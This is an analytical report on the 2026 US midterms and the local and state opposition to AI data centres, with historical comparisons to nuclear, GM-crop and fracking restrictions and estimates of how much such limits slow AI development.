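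White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. About two-thirds of the $250 million came from the crypto industry, so these totals are weaker evidence about AI than the headline suggests.

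Super PACs often advertise much better records. In White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, a Fairshake spokesman puts its success rate at about 92 per cent. White separates the races by how close they were expected to be:

| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

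Even if Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, its overall win rate would have been 80 per cent. A committee can raise this rate by spending small amounts on candidates who are certain to win. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent supported losing candidates, which is a better indication of its influence on voters.

Spending on safe seats may still buy a committee influence, because a member of Congress from a safe district has the same vote on preemption as one from a marginal district and may remember who helped. This approach makes sense when the committee's industry is unpopular, since its advertisements may hurt the candidate it supports in a close race. But goodwill influences legislators less than fear does, and White argues that much of these committees' influence came from legislators' fear of their dominance.

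### Whether AI decided any race

Democrats won their largest congressional victory in half a century, so almost any issue they campaigned on can look as if it helped them win. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the Iran war and the usual midterm losses of the president's party among the reasons to expect a Democratic win. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes voters who were united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most.

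The governors' races offer some evidence that AI affected the elections. Democrats won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included tough positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, notes that all three had promised moratoriums. But Democrats won almost everywhere, and becoming more sceptical of data centres as the election approached did not always help sitting governors. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both did so, but Abbott, a Republican, lost, while Shapiro, a Democrat, won.

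Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87 per cent) known to have lost by the next day were AI boosters. That doesn't show whether boosters were more likely to lose than other House Republicans, because it leaves out those who kept their seats. If 87 per cent of those were also boosters, the two groups lost at the same rate.

CBS News reports that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, and concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But Democrats are likelier to oppose data centres, so this pattern would appear even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. In the University of Massachusetts survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed a local data centre. At those rates, Democrats would make up 59 per cent of the opponents in a group with equal numbers from each party. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed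 a local data centre, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group has an interest in the result, and voters can prefer a party on an issue without voting for it because of that issue.

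Evidence on whether messages about AI help Democrats is mixed. Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. These experiments can show cause and effect, but they measure people's answers just after watching a video, without the replies and competing advertisements of a real campaign. In the election, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to gain from the contrast. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message.

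Primaries remove the effect of the national swing because all the candidates belong to one party. Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* attributes Cindy Holscher's victory over a more centrist rival in the Democratic primary for governor of Kansas to the data centre issue. But Kansas Republicans nominated Ty Masterson despite attacks over tax incentives for data centres. The evidence is stronger near Festus, Missouri, where residents were fighting a $6 billion project. A Republican who criticised how officials had communicated about it beat several others who had taken no public position. Data centres may well have decided that race, but it was for a county office.

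A small group of voters could also have decided a close congressional race. If 3 per cent of voters put data centres first, and a quarter of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat as a result, the margin would move by 1.5 percentage points, because each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other. That would be enough to change the winner in a very close district, but not to explain a national landslide. Aronoff suggests that New Jersey's second district, where Democrats won a surprise victory, may have been such a race.

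To test this, researchers could compare precincts near a proposed data centre with others that had similar incomes, electricity prices and past election results. If data centres changed votes, the precincts near the site should have swung further towards whichever candidate opposed the project, and only after residents learned of it. Surveys of the same people before and after a proposal would show whether the voters who switched had objected to it. To conclude that data centres decided the race, researchers would also have to show that the extra swing across the whole district was larger than the winner's margin.

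## When opposition produces lasting restrictions: the cases compared

Opponents of AI have won hundreds of local limits on data centres but no limit on how capable a model may be. The table below uses Germany as the example of the nuclear phase-outs, and it measures the duration of restrictions still in force up to December 2026.

| Case | Trigger event | Veto points | Substitute | Organised defenders | Party that took up the cause | Restriction reached | Years it lasted |
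|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Three Mile Island, after orders had collapsed | Hearings, courts, state laws, evacuation plans | Coal, later gas | Utilities, federal government | None nationally | Some plants stopped; moratorium in California | At least 49 in California |
| German phase-out | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Parliament, courts | Coal, imports, renewables | Utilities, until the state compensated them | Greens, then SPD, then CDU | Phase-out | 15 since the 2011 law |
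| GM crops in Europe | BSE, which GM crops did not cause | Votes of EU governments | Ordinary soya and maize | Seed companies | Greens in several governments | De facto moratorium; market withdrawal | About 5; about 27 |
| Nuclear freeze | None; fear of Reagan's arms build-up | Congress's control of spending | Existing weapons | Pentagon, contractors | Democrats | No freeze; moratorium on US nuclear tests | 34 for the tests |
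| Facial recognition and chatbots | Wrongful arrests; children's deaths | Councils, state legislatures, courts | Ordinary detective work; safer chatbots | Police; AI companies | Both parties, on chatbots | Use bans; safety rules | 1 to 7; about 1 |
| Data centres | None; bills, noise and secret deals | Zoning, utilities, local ballots | A site elsewhere | Developers, building unions | Democrats and some Republicans | Over 300 moratoriums, some bans | Usually 1 |
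| Pause on frontier AI | A researcher's resignation | None that campaigners could use | Existing models | AI companies, White House | Sanders and a few Democrats | None | 0 |
| State AI laws | None | State legislatures, US Senate | Disclosure in place of limits | AI companies' super PACs | Democrats in California and New York | Disclosure rules | Under 1 |

### Veto points and substitutes

Six conditions might explain why some restrictions last: a visible accident, a cheap substitute, a local veto point, a party that gains votes from the issue, firms that need consumers' goodwill, and weak economic or military rivalry. With only eight cases, the lasting restrictions could share a condition by chance. Exceptions are more informative, because a single restriction that lasted without a condition shows that the condition is not necessary.

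Every restriction needed someone who could refuse the technology and whom opponents could influence. For GM food in Britain, that was a supermarket chain. The decision-maker did not have to be local, since Germany's parliament closed the reactors and national governments blocked GM crops. But local veto points do make restrictions quicker to win, because a few hundred residents can frighten a town council but are a negligible share of a national electorate. The US government can stop an AI model, as it showed in June 2026, but campaigners for a pause have had little influence over it, which is probably the main reason they have won no restriction.

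Having a substitute for the restricted technology seems to matter more for keeping a restriction than for passing one. Sweden and Belgium set deadlines for closing their reactors without having secured replacement power, and both later abandoned the deadlines. British supermarkets kept their promises to avoid GM ingredients longer than their promises to avoid GM animal feed, which was harder to replace.

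The substitute does not have to be cheap, however. Germany kept to its nuclear phase-out even though it cost billions of euros a year, probably because the people who bore the cost could not tell that the phase-out had caused it.

### Parties, exposed firms and rivalry

A party that gains votes from the issue helps most when opponents need a national law. Councils and companies have often acted without a national law, as in San Francisco's facial recognition ban and the supermarkets' withdrawal of GM food. Having a sympathetic party in government is also not enough. Nuclear Engineering International notes that Finland kept building reactors although its Greens had served in government. The Finnish Greens left the cabinet over new reactors in 2002 and 2014, and both times the other parties kept governing without them. In Germany in 1998, the SPD had no majority without the Greens, so their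 threat to leave was much stronger.

Large parties' behaviour may matter more than small parties'. In the conclusion to Müller and Thurner's *The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Western Europe* (2017), Müller, Thurner and Schulze find that mainstream parties were remarkably flexible about nuclear power when government office was at stake. The book covers 16 countries over more than 60 years. A related MZES project, *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, concludes that public opinion was an important driver of policy but that politicians made critical decisions with considerable autonomy. This is consistent with the record of the CDU, which extended reactor lifetimes in 2010 against public opinion and voted to close the reactors a year later.

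Firms that depend on consumers' goodwill give in to opposition faster, as supermarkets and Character.AI did. But opponents also closed plants owned by utilities whose customers could not easily switch providers, so dependence on goodwill helps opponents but isn't necessary for them to succeed.

The campaigns for a nuclear freeze and a pause on AI faced the strongest rivalry between countries, and neither won a halt. Yet the American moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted 34 years despite rivalry with Russia and China. Those countries had also stopped testing by 1996, and the United States could maintain its existing warheads without explosions. Strong rivalry therefore seems to prevent a government from giving up something it considers decisive while its rival continues, but it does not rule out a limit that both sides observe and can accept without such a loss.

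### Cross-country studies of nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the best test of whether accidents cause restrictions, because many countries learned of the same accident on the same day. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that responses to Fukushima ranged from faster phase-outs to continued expansion. Complete phase-outs are rare. *Nuclear power phase-out* (doc.surf) lists only Italy, Germany and Taiwan as having permanently closed all their working plants, out of more than 30 countries that have had them. Lithuania and Kazakhstan also closed their only plants, but not because of a domestic anti-nuclear movement.

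In the master's thesis *Nuclear disasters as critical junctures*, Cornelisse (2023) examined ten Western European countries, each after Fukushima and after either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, for a total of 20 cases. In six of them, the country decided to phase out nuclear power or build no more plants. Cornelisse recorded whether each of five conditions was present, and the table counts the policy changes with and without each one.

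| Condition | Policy changed where present | Policy changed where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents had a real place in the policy debate | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Media coverage amplified the risks | 5 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| An election was due within 60 weeks | 4 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Nuclear power's share of electricity was below average | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Energy imports were below average | 2 of 9 | 4 of 11 |

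Policy never changed where a pro-nuclear coalition dominated the debate. An approaching election made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because voters had other concerns or because a referendum settled the matter, as in Italy in 2011. Cornelisse finds that low dependence on nuclear power or imported energy made policy change more likely only in combination with other conditions. With five conditions and only 20 cases, some combinations will fit the results by chance.

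The judgement about who had a place in the debate is also open to question. Cornelisse classes the West German debate after Chernobyl as dominated by supporters of nuclear power, although the Greens were already in parliament and the SPD adopted a phase-out policy within months. Moving that case to the other group would change the top row to 6 of 11 and 0 of 9. A contested debate would still look necessary for lasting restrictions, but even further from sufficient.

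Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, followed 12 democracies for two years after the accident. They suggest, as hypotheses for later research, that policy is more likely to change when intense protest matches public opinion and has major political allies, and that protest grows more easily from debates and organisations that existed before the accident.

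Statistical studies with larger samples disagree about the effects of nuclear accidents, partly because they measure different things. Csereklyei (2013) measured the capacity of reactors under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, and found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, although the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Three Mile Island and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland had no worldwide effect. An earlier study by Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei reviews, found that both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced construction.

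Csereklyei also found no significant effect of interest rates, although they contributed to many American cancellations. State-owned utilities in other countries may have been less exposed to them.

In *Failing the formative phase*, Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) examined why many countries never adopted nuclear power. They studied whether and when 79 countries connected their first sizeable reactor to the grid between 1950 and 2018. Growth in electricity demand, the size of the economy, dependence on energy imports and ties to a supplier country explained most of the pattern, while accidents played a minor role. Because the study is about adoption, it provides little evidence about why countries close reactors they already have.

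In *Same events, different trajectories*, Dei, Locatelli and colleagues compared how France, Britain, Germany and Italy responded to the 1970s oil crisis, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They conclude that conditions before each event, especially political support, media coverage and public money, determined the response more than the event did. They list 21 factors for only four countries, so the comparison can't establish which factors were decisive.

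A country may keep a technology even after an accident there. In Japan, the public influenced government policy through a national debate on energy in 2012, but White (2015) reports in *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* that this influence ended with a change of government. In Europe, opposition to nuclear power rose after Chernobyl but returned to its earlier level within five years in some countries, according to polling data published by EUROPP, a politics blog. A visible accident is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting restrictions. It gives opponents a limited period of public attention, and those who already have allies are best able to use it.

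### Reviews of technologies that people gave up

Two collections of cases are offered as evidence that societies can refuse a tempting technology. AI Impacts's list includes nuclear power in the United States, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts reports that most of the global pauses it knows of lasted about 50 years. It argues mainly against the claim that only a worldwide police state could stop AI for long. Its reason is that innovation in an industry usually depends on a few cities with unusual concentrations of skill and money, and when regulation crushes the industry in one of them, the work typically does not move abroad.

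AI Impacts' list shows that restraint can last for decades under ordinary governments. It doesn't show how often this happens, because AI Impacts was looking for cases of restraint. AI Impacts also accepts that societies ban few technologies. Some examples are weak. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them, and it is unclear whether any army was seriously tempted to clone its best soldiers.

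*Efficacy of AI activism* estimates how many percentage points protest added to the probability of restraint in six areas: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, GM crops and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Its author, Charlie Harrison, had taken part in AI protests and spent two to four hours on each case.

| Outcome | Estimated contribution of protest |
|---|---|
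| Stricter British emissions targets in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| National bans on CFCs in the 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

The estimates are rough, but it seems right that they are lowest for treaties, since many governments had to accept them. SCoPEx was a university project with no customers, and its planned test would not have released particles, so Harvard gave up little by stopping it.

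One reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that the original calculation treated success as certain once people had protested. If protest raised the chance of a ban from 50 to 80 per cent, it contributed 30 percentage points, but the original method would have credited it with 50. Harrison corrected the definition. Another reader suspected hindsight bias, because a technology that protesters stopped may later look as if it would have failed anyway. If so, studies will miss some successes as well as many failures.

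One objection is that AI companies can spend more on lobbying and that governments consider AI vital to competitiveness. Harrison replied that Germany's 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes had been worth about €73 billion to energy companies, and they lost it anyway. This is a good answer on money but a less convincing one on competitiveness, because Germany did not fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage by keeping its reactors.

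### Fracking, recombinant DNA and a plutonium-powered spacecraft

The eight cases include several famous successes, so this section also tests the conditions on others. Fracking, which releases gas by forcing fluid into rock at high pressure, is a useful comparison because the same gas-bearing shale lies under New York and Pennsylvania. New York's governor ordered a new environmental review in 2008, and the state issued no permits for large-scale fracking while the review continued. More than a hundred towns passed their own bans or moratoriums. Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a statewide ban in December 2014, six weeks after winning re-election, and the legislature made it law in 2020.

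By 2014, companies had drilled thousands of wells in Pennsylvania. Landowners were receiving royalties, and counties a share of a fee on each well. Opponents there could show more actual damage, including contaminated drinking water, but far more people stood to lose money from restrictions. Pennsylvania became the second-largest gas-producing state.

Opponents of fracking in New York could block it locally, the state could use gas from Pennsylvania instead, and there was no established local industry to defend fracking. Falling gas prices and less promising rock also made the state's ban cheaper. The ban has lasted twelve years, but New Yorkers still burn gas from Pennsylvania.

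Timing may be the most important difference. Opponents in New York obtained a halt before drilling had many beneficiaries, as did opponents of GM crops in Europe and of the GM aubergine in India. Having few organised defenders may therefore matter as much as any of the six conditions.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Harvard was planning a laboratory for such work, and some scientists feared that a modified microbe might escape, though no accident had occurred. The council appointed a board of residents to hear from both sides, and in February 1977 it allowed the research under federal guidelines and some local safeguards.

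Cambridge's moratorium lasted seven months, and the city later became one of the world's main biotechnology centres. Local veto power was enough to stop the work temporarily, but the board's question had an answer both sides could accept. Data-centre moratoriums that give a town time to write rules may end the same way.

Opponents of the Cassini spacecraft failed outright. NASA planned to launch it toward Saturn in 1997 with about 33 kilograms of plutonium fuel, and protesters feared that an accident at launch or during a later flight past Earth would spread the plutonium. Some protested at Cape Canaveral, where police made arrests, and others asked a federal court to stop the launch. The court refused, and Cassini launched that October.

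Protesters had a frightening scenario but no accident to point to. No large party supported them, and no local authority could refuse a permit. NASA maintained that solar panels would not work so far from the Sun, so there was no accepted substitute. After the launch, the only thing left to campaign against was a single flight past Earth two years later.

### Whether an AI disaster would bring strict limits

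Many people on both sides of the AI debate expect a disaster to change everything. The writer David Chapman doubted this because governments had done little to prevent the next pandemic even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* replies that people saw the pandemic as a natural event, whereas they could blame a company for an AI disaster. It compares this to Three Mile Island, which was followed by stricter nuclear regulation.

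Later events give the reply some support. In April 2025, five years after the pandemic began, the White House endorsed the theory that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The next month President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or more contagious. Officials restricted the research once they blamed it for the pandemic.

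Readers of the forum post saw other difficulties. One imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city and experts disagreeing for a year about whether an AI, hackers or terrorists had set it off. By the time the evidence pointed to AI, the public would have moved on. Another noted that governments had regulated nuclear power but largely left nuclear weapons alone. After an AI disaster, they might similarly stop the public from buying powerful chips while letting the leading laboratories carry on.

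The nuclear record suggests that strict limits are possible but far from certain. A major policy change followed a foreign accident in only six of Cornelisse's 20 cases. An AI disaster could affect policy in more countries, because people in many countries use the same few models and so would not see it as a foreign problem.

The harms AI has already caused have mostly led to narrow rules. False matches led Detroit to limit arrests based on facial recognition, and children's deaths led states to regulate companion chatbots. Legislators would probably respond to a larger disaster with another narrow rule, such as a ban on AI controlling power grids, if they could trace the disaster to one use. A limit on frontier models would be more likely if people believed that a model's general abilities had caused the harm and that the next model would be worse.

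### A government order without a mass movement

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. This is the strongest restriction on frontier models so far, and it did not come from a mass movement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

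Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Officials had imposed the order without a new law or public vote, so they could lift it the same way, and campaigners for a pause could do little to keep it in force. But the order weakens the argument that governments have no practical way to stop a frontier model, at least when the developer is an American company.

### How well AI fits the pattern

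In *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman compares AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and lead to further inventions. He argues that such technologies nearly always spread, even if a government delays them. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had no printing press until 1727 but eventually adopted the technology.

Harrison objects that individual tinkerers developed many of the earlier technologies, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI. A delay could also matter a great deal even if the technology eventually spread. Suleyman's comparison better fits a ban on AI in general, and Harrison's a halt to the largest new models. The concentrated chip supply chain, which AI Impacts also mentions, gives governments another place to intervene.

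AI's many uses make a general halt harder because many groups would oppose it, from programmers to hospitals and armies. They also make narrow restrictions easier, because a legislature can restrict one use without giving most users a reason to resist. Limits on companion chatbots for children, for example, take nothing from programmers.

The lack of a substitute is also a problem for anyone who wants to stop frontier AI. The chemical company DuPont came to support limits on CFCs partly because it could sell the replacements, but AI developers have no comparable product to sell. For users, though, today's model is a reasonable substitute for the next one. A freeze on new models would let people keep the tools they have, so it is easier to defend than a ban on existing models. Investors who have paid for the next model would still lose money.

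One reader of *Efficacy of AI activism* pointed out that people turned against most of the technologies on its list only after using them. Campaigners who fear extinction want a halt before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards may be too late. By acting early, they would face fewer defenders of the technology, as in New York's fracking dispute, but they would also have no victims to point to.

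AI is also harder to withdraw than a reactor or a crop. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone with a copy and suitable computers can keep running it, even if future models are restricted.

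## How much these restrictions slow AI development

Opponents of data centres have won nearly every local vote, but refusing a data centre slows AI development only if it leaves developers with less computing power. So far, developers have lost very little. New York's order had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity by the end of October 2026. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that more than 50 gigawatts would be added worldwide in 2027, including 38 gigawatts in the United States. The order therefore delayed the equivalent of about 2 per cent of that year's global growth, or just under 3 per cent of US growth.

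Investors reacted to the midterm elections as if much more were at stake. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 per cent. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States*, reported that about 40 per cent of pending American capacity was in states whose newly elected governors had promised to stop or pause construction. Goldman Sachs, cited by Stanciuc, estimated that about 45 per cent was in states likely to restrict data centres. Both figures describe where developers plan to build and don't estimate how much of that capacity they will lose.

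### From a refused permit to a slower model

If a county refuses a permit for a data centre, the developer loses the site, and unless it finds another, the data centre opens late or never. The AI company that would have used it then has fewer chips running, so it trains smaller models or tests fewer ideas, and its results come later. Any of these steps may not happen, so a refused permit doesn't always slow AI development.

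Developers keep their sites under many moratoriums. Local moratoriums have held up 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in the areas they cover, according to a SemiAnalysis audit reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of the rest already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until after the moratorium expired.

Blocking a data centre may not reduce the number of working chips either. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. If manufacturers can supply chips for only 55 gigawatts of data centres and developers are building 60, opponents could block 5 gigawatts without reducing the world's computing power.

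A company that runs short of computing power can choose what to cut. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for research on more capable models and 19 per cent for serving customers. If it lost a tenth of its total, it could protect all of that research by roughly halving the computing power it uses to serve customers. But it would lose revenue that pays for its next chips, so the slowdown might come a year or two later.

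Delays to data centres are also poor evidence that opposition has succeeded. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 might be late, but the causes included power shortages as well as protest. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes a similar claim and traces it to a news story about dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

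### An estimate for 2028

Opponents can do little to reduce the data center capacity due in 2027. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) count 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 largest state markets, with roughly three-quarters already under construction. They expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and builders have not started on most of it.

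If 45 per cent of that is in states likely to restrict data centres, restrictions could affect about 28 gigawatts. The table shows two cases based on this figure.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed capacity | 28 GW | 28 GW |
| Share that restrictions stop from going ahead as planned | 11% | 60% |
| Affected capacity | 3.1 GW | 16.8 GW |
| Of which: moved, and open by the end of 2028 | 50% | 25% |
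| Of which: delayed beyond 2028 | 40% | 50% |
| Of which: cancelled | 10% | 25% |
| Missing at the end of 2028 | 1.5 GW | 12.6 GW |
| Share of expected US additions in 2028 | 2.5% | 20% |

The low case uses 11 per cent, the rate SemiAnalysis found for local moratoriums (2.3 out of 21 gigawatts). The high case uses 60 per cent, which assumes that states stop issuing permits well into 2027 and that most projects still need one. The split between moved, delayed and cancelled capacity is a guess in both cases. Most of the missing capacity would open later, and only 0.3 gigawatts in the low case and 4.2 in the high case would be cancelled.

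The result depends mostly on the share of projects that restrictions stop. In the low case, raising that share alone from 11 to 60 per cent increases the missing capacity from 1.5 to 8.4 gigawatts. Keeping the share at 11 per cent and using the high case's split increases it only to 2.3 gigawatts.

That share depends mostly on Texas, which accounts for close to 30 per cent of expected American additions in 2028. The grid operator's audit is due on 10 December, and Governor Abbott could reopen permitting soon afterwards, before he leaves office. The freeze will have lasted about eight months if his successor, Gina Hinojosa, keeps it until the legislative session ends on 31 May, or nearly a year if she waits for new laws to take effect in late summer. Without Texas, the high case falls to about 4.5 gigawatts, or 7 per cent.

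Barkin and colleagues worry much less about states that only impose conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades or studying water use. A developer can meet those conditions by spending more, but no amount of spending will get a project through when the state has stopped issuing a permit it needs.

### Where the capacity goes

When a town blocks a data centre, developers usually try another town first. San Marcos, Texas, voted 5 to 2 in early 2026 against rezoning about 200 acres for a $1.5 billion data-centre campus, but the developer was free to apply elsewhere. State-wide pauses make moving to another town harder, but Virginia and Mississippi, two other large markets, held no state elections in November.

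Other countries could easily build the capacity missing in the low case. The forecasts for 2027 imply that they will add at least 12 gigawatts between them, so replacing all 12.6 gigawatts missing in the high case would require them to roughly double their construction. Few countries have that much spare power, and connecting it would take years.

Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) noted that restrictions could push developers towards this, which could make computing more expensive. Texas has largely ruled out this option for now, because its permit freeze also covers on-site power.

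Companies can also add capacity on land they already hold. According to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction at existing and new sites by November and planned about 13 gigawatts for 2027. SpaceX was not responding to restrictions, but its example shows why restrictions hinder a company more if it still needs land.

It is unclear whether opponents have slowed Project Jupiter, the complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico. SemiAnalysis reported a delay at Oracle's New Mexico site involving force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a missed deadline for reasons outside a party's control. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention force majeure alongside absent workers and late suppliers, so the delay is weak evidence that opponents slowed the project. New Mexico's next governor has promised to stop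 or pause construction, which could affect any part of the complex that still needs a state permit.

### Why progress slows by less than computing power

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits them with most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Kaplan also writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. California's vetoed SB 1047 applied only above that number, so it probably would not have covered them.

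Yet Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, originally from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

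If research computing falls by 20 per cent and labour stays the same, progress slows to 0.8^0.45, or about 90 per cent, of its former speed, so a year's progress would take five or six weeks longer. In the low case, where research computing falls by 2.5 per cent, it would take about four days longer.

Developers would also have less computing power for training the model itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, better algorithms would make up for a 20 per cent smaller training run in about three weeks to two and a half months.

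With both effects combined, a year-long shortage would set AI back by roughly two to four months in the high case and by less than two weeks in the low case. These estimates are probably too high on average, because they apply the percentage shortfall in new capacity to all of a developer's computing, including the chips it already runs and would still have.

One company could still lose much more than the average. If a permit freeze stopped work on Nexus Hubbard, the Texas site meant mostly for Anthropic, Anthropic would lose far more than its rivals.

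Algorithms and computing power are also less separate than the calculation assumes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In a hypothetical example, the same technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at a small scale and 4 at a large one. A developer without enough chips for the large run would miss most of that gain, so losing computing power could also reduce its algorithmic progress.

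### Whether delay makes AI safer

Some supporters of data-centre limits mainly want time for governments to write rules. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal bill to pause new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that few people expected the bill to advance.

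By the estimate above, local and state restrictions would delay AI development by a few months at most, and the delay would help only if somebody made use of it. A better argument for the restrictions may be that fighting for them builds political capacity. Residents who had never attended a council meeting now run campaigns, and candidates for governor have learned that promising a pause is popular. But many of those residents object to noise or electricity bills, and might stop campaigning once a developer fixed those problems.

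Critics reply that the restrictions are poorly targeted. Turner Lee and West argue that slower construction will not stop demand for computing. A zoning board cannot distinguish a building that will train a dangerous model from one that will store hospital records, and it has no reason to consider which AI company is more careful. Anthropic has supported stronger safeguards, yet a long construction freeze in Texas could hurt it more than it would hurt a rival that already has land elsewhere.

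The scarcity of chips makes this objection stronger. If an American developer has nowhere to install its chips, other buyers will want them, and some may take fewer precautions. So far the delays have been too small to show whether this happens. The problem is smaller if the chips go to another careful company or reach the same developer six months late.

Several researchers would rather limit how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies shift much of their computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers, with independent auditors verifying how they use it. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. By the equation above, cutting that share from 64 to 15 per cent would roughly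 halve the speed of software progress. This effect is much larger than the high case for data centres, and it would not require anyone to block their construction.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that this measure does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

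Both proposals need the companies' cooperation or a national law, whereas a town can refuse a permit on its own. Larsen and Dean don't think their own delay would be enough either, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

### Dependence on AI and the cost of waiting

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt, and argues in *The Closing Window* that restraint becomes harder the longer governments wait. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, the most visible drawbacks of restricting it grow. Investors commit money on the assumption that models will keep improving, and AI companies gain more power to lobby. Barnett classes dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better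 method.

The history of other technologies partly supports the argument that dependence on a technology makes it harder to restrict. New York banned fracking before the state had a fracking industry to oppose the ban, but Germany phased out nuclear power after relying on it for decades. Barnett also accepts that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI as its use spreads.

It is harder to know when it will be too late to act. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would apply in any year, whatever the evidence, so it is more convincing for precautions that cause little disruption than for an immediate halt. Most of Barnett's recommendations are precautions of this kind, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and developing ways to check whether a data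 centre is training a model or only running one.

Data-centre restrictions could make a later agreement to limit AI training harder to verify. Governments can monitor AI chips more easily while most of them sit in a few large American data centres. If local bans scatter the chips among smaller sites and more countries, inspectors will have more places to search.
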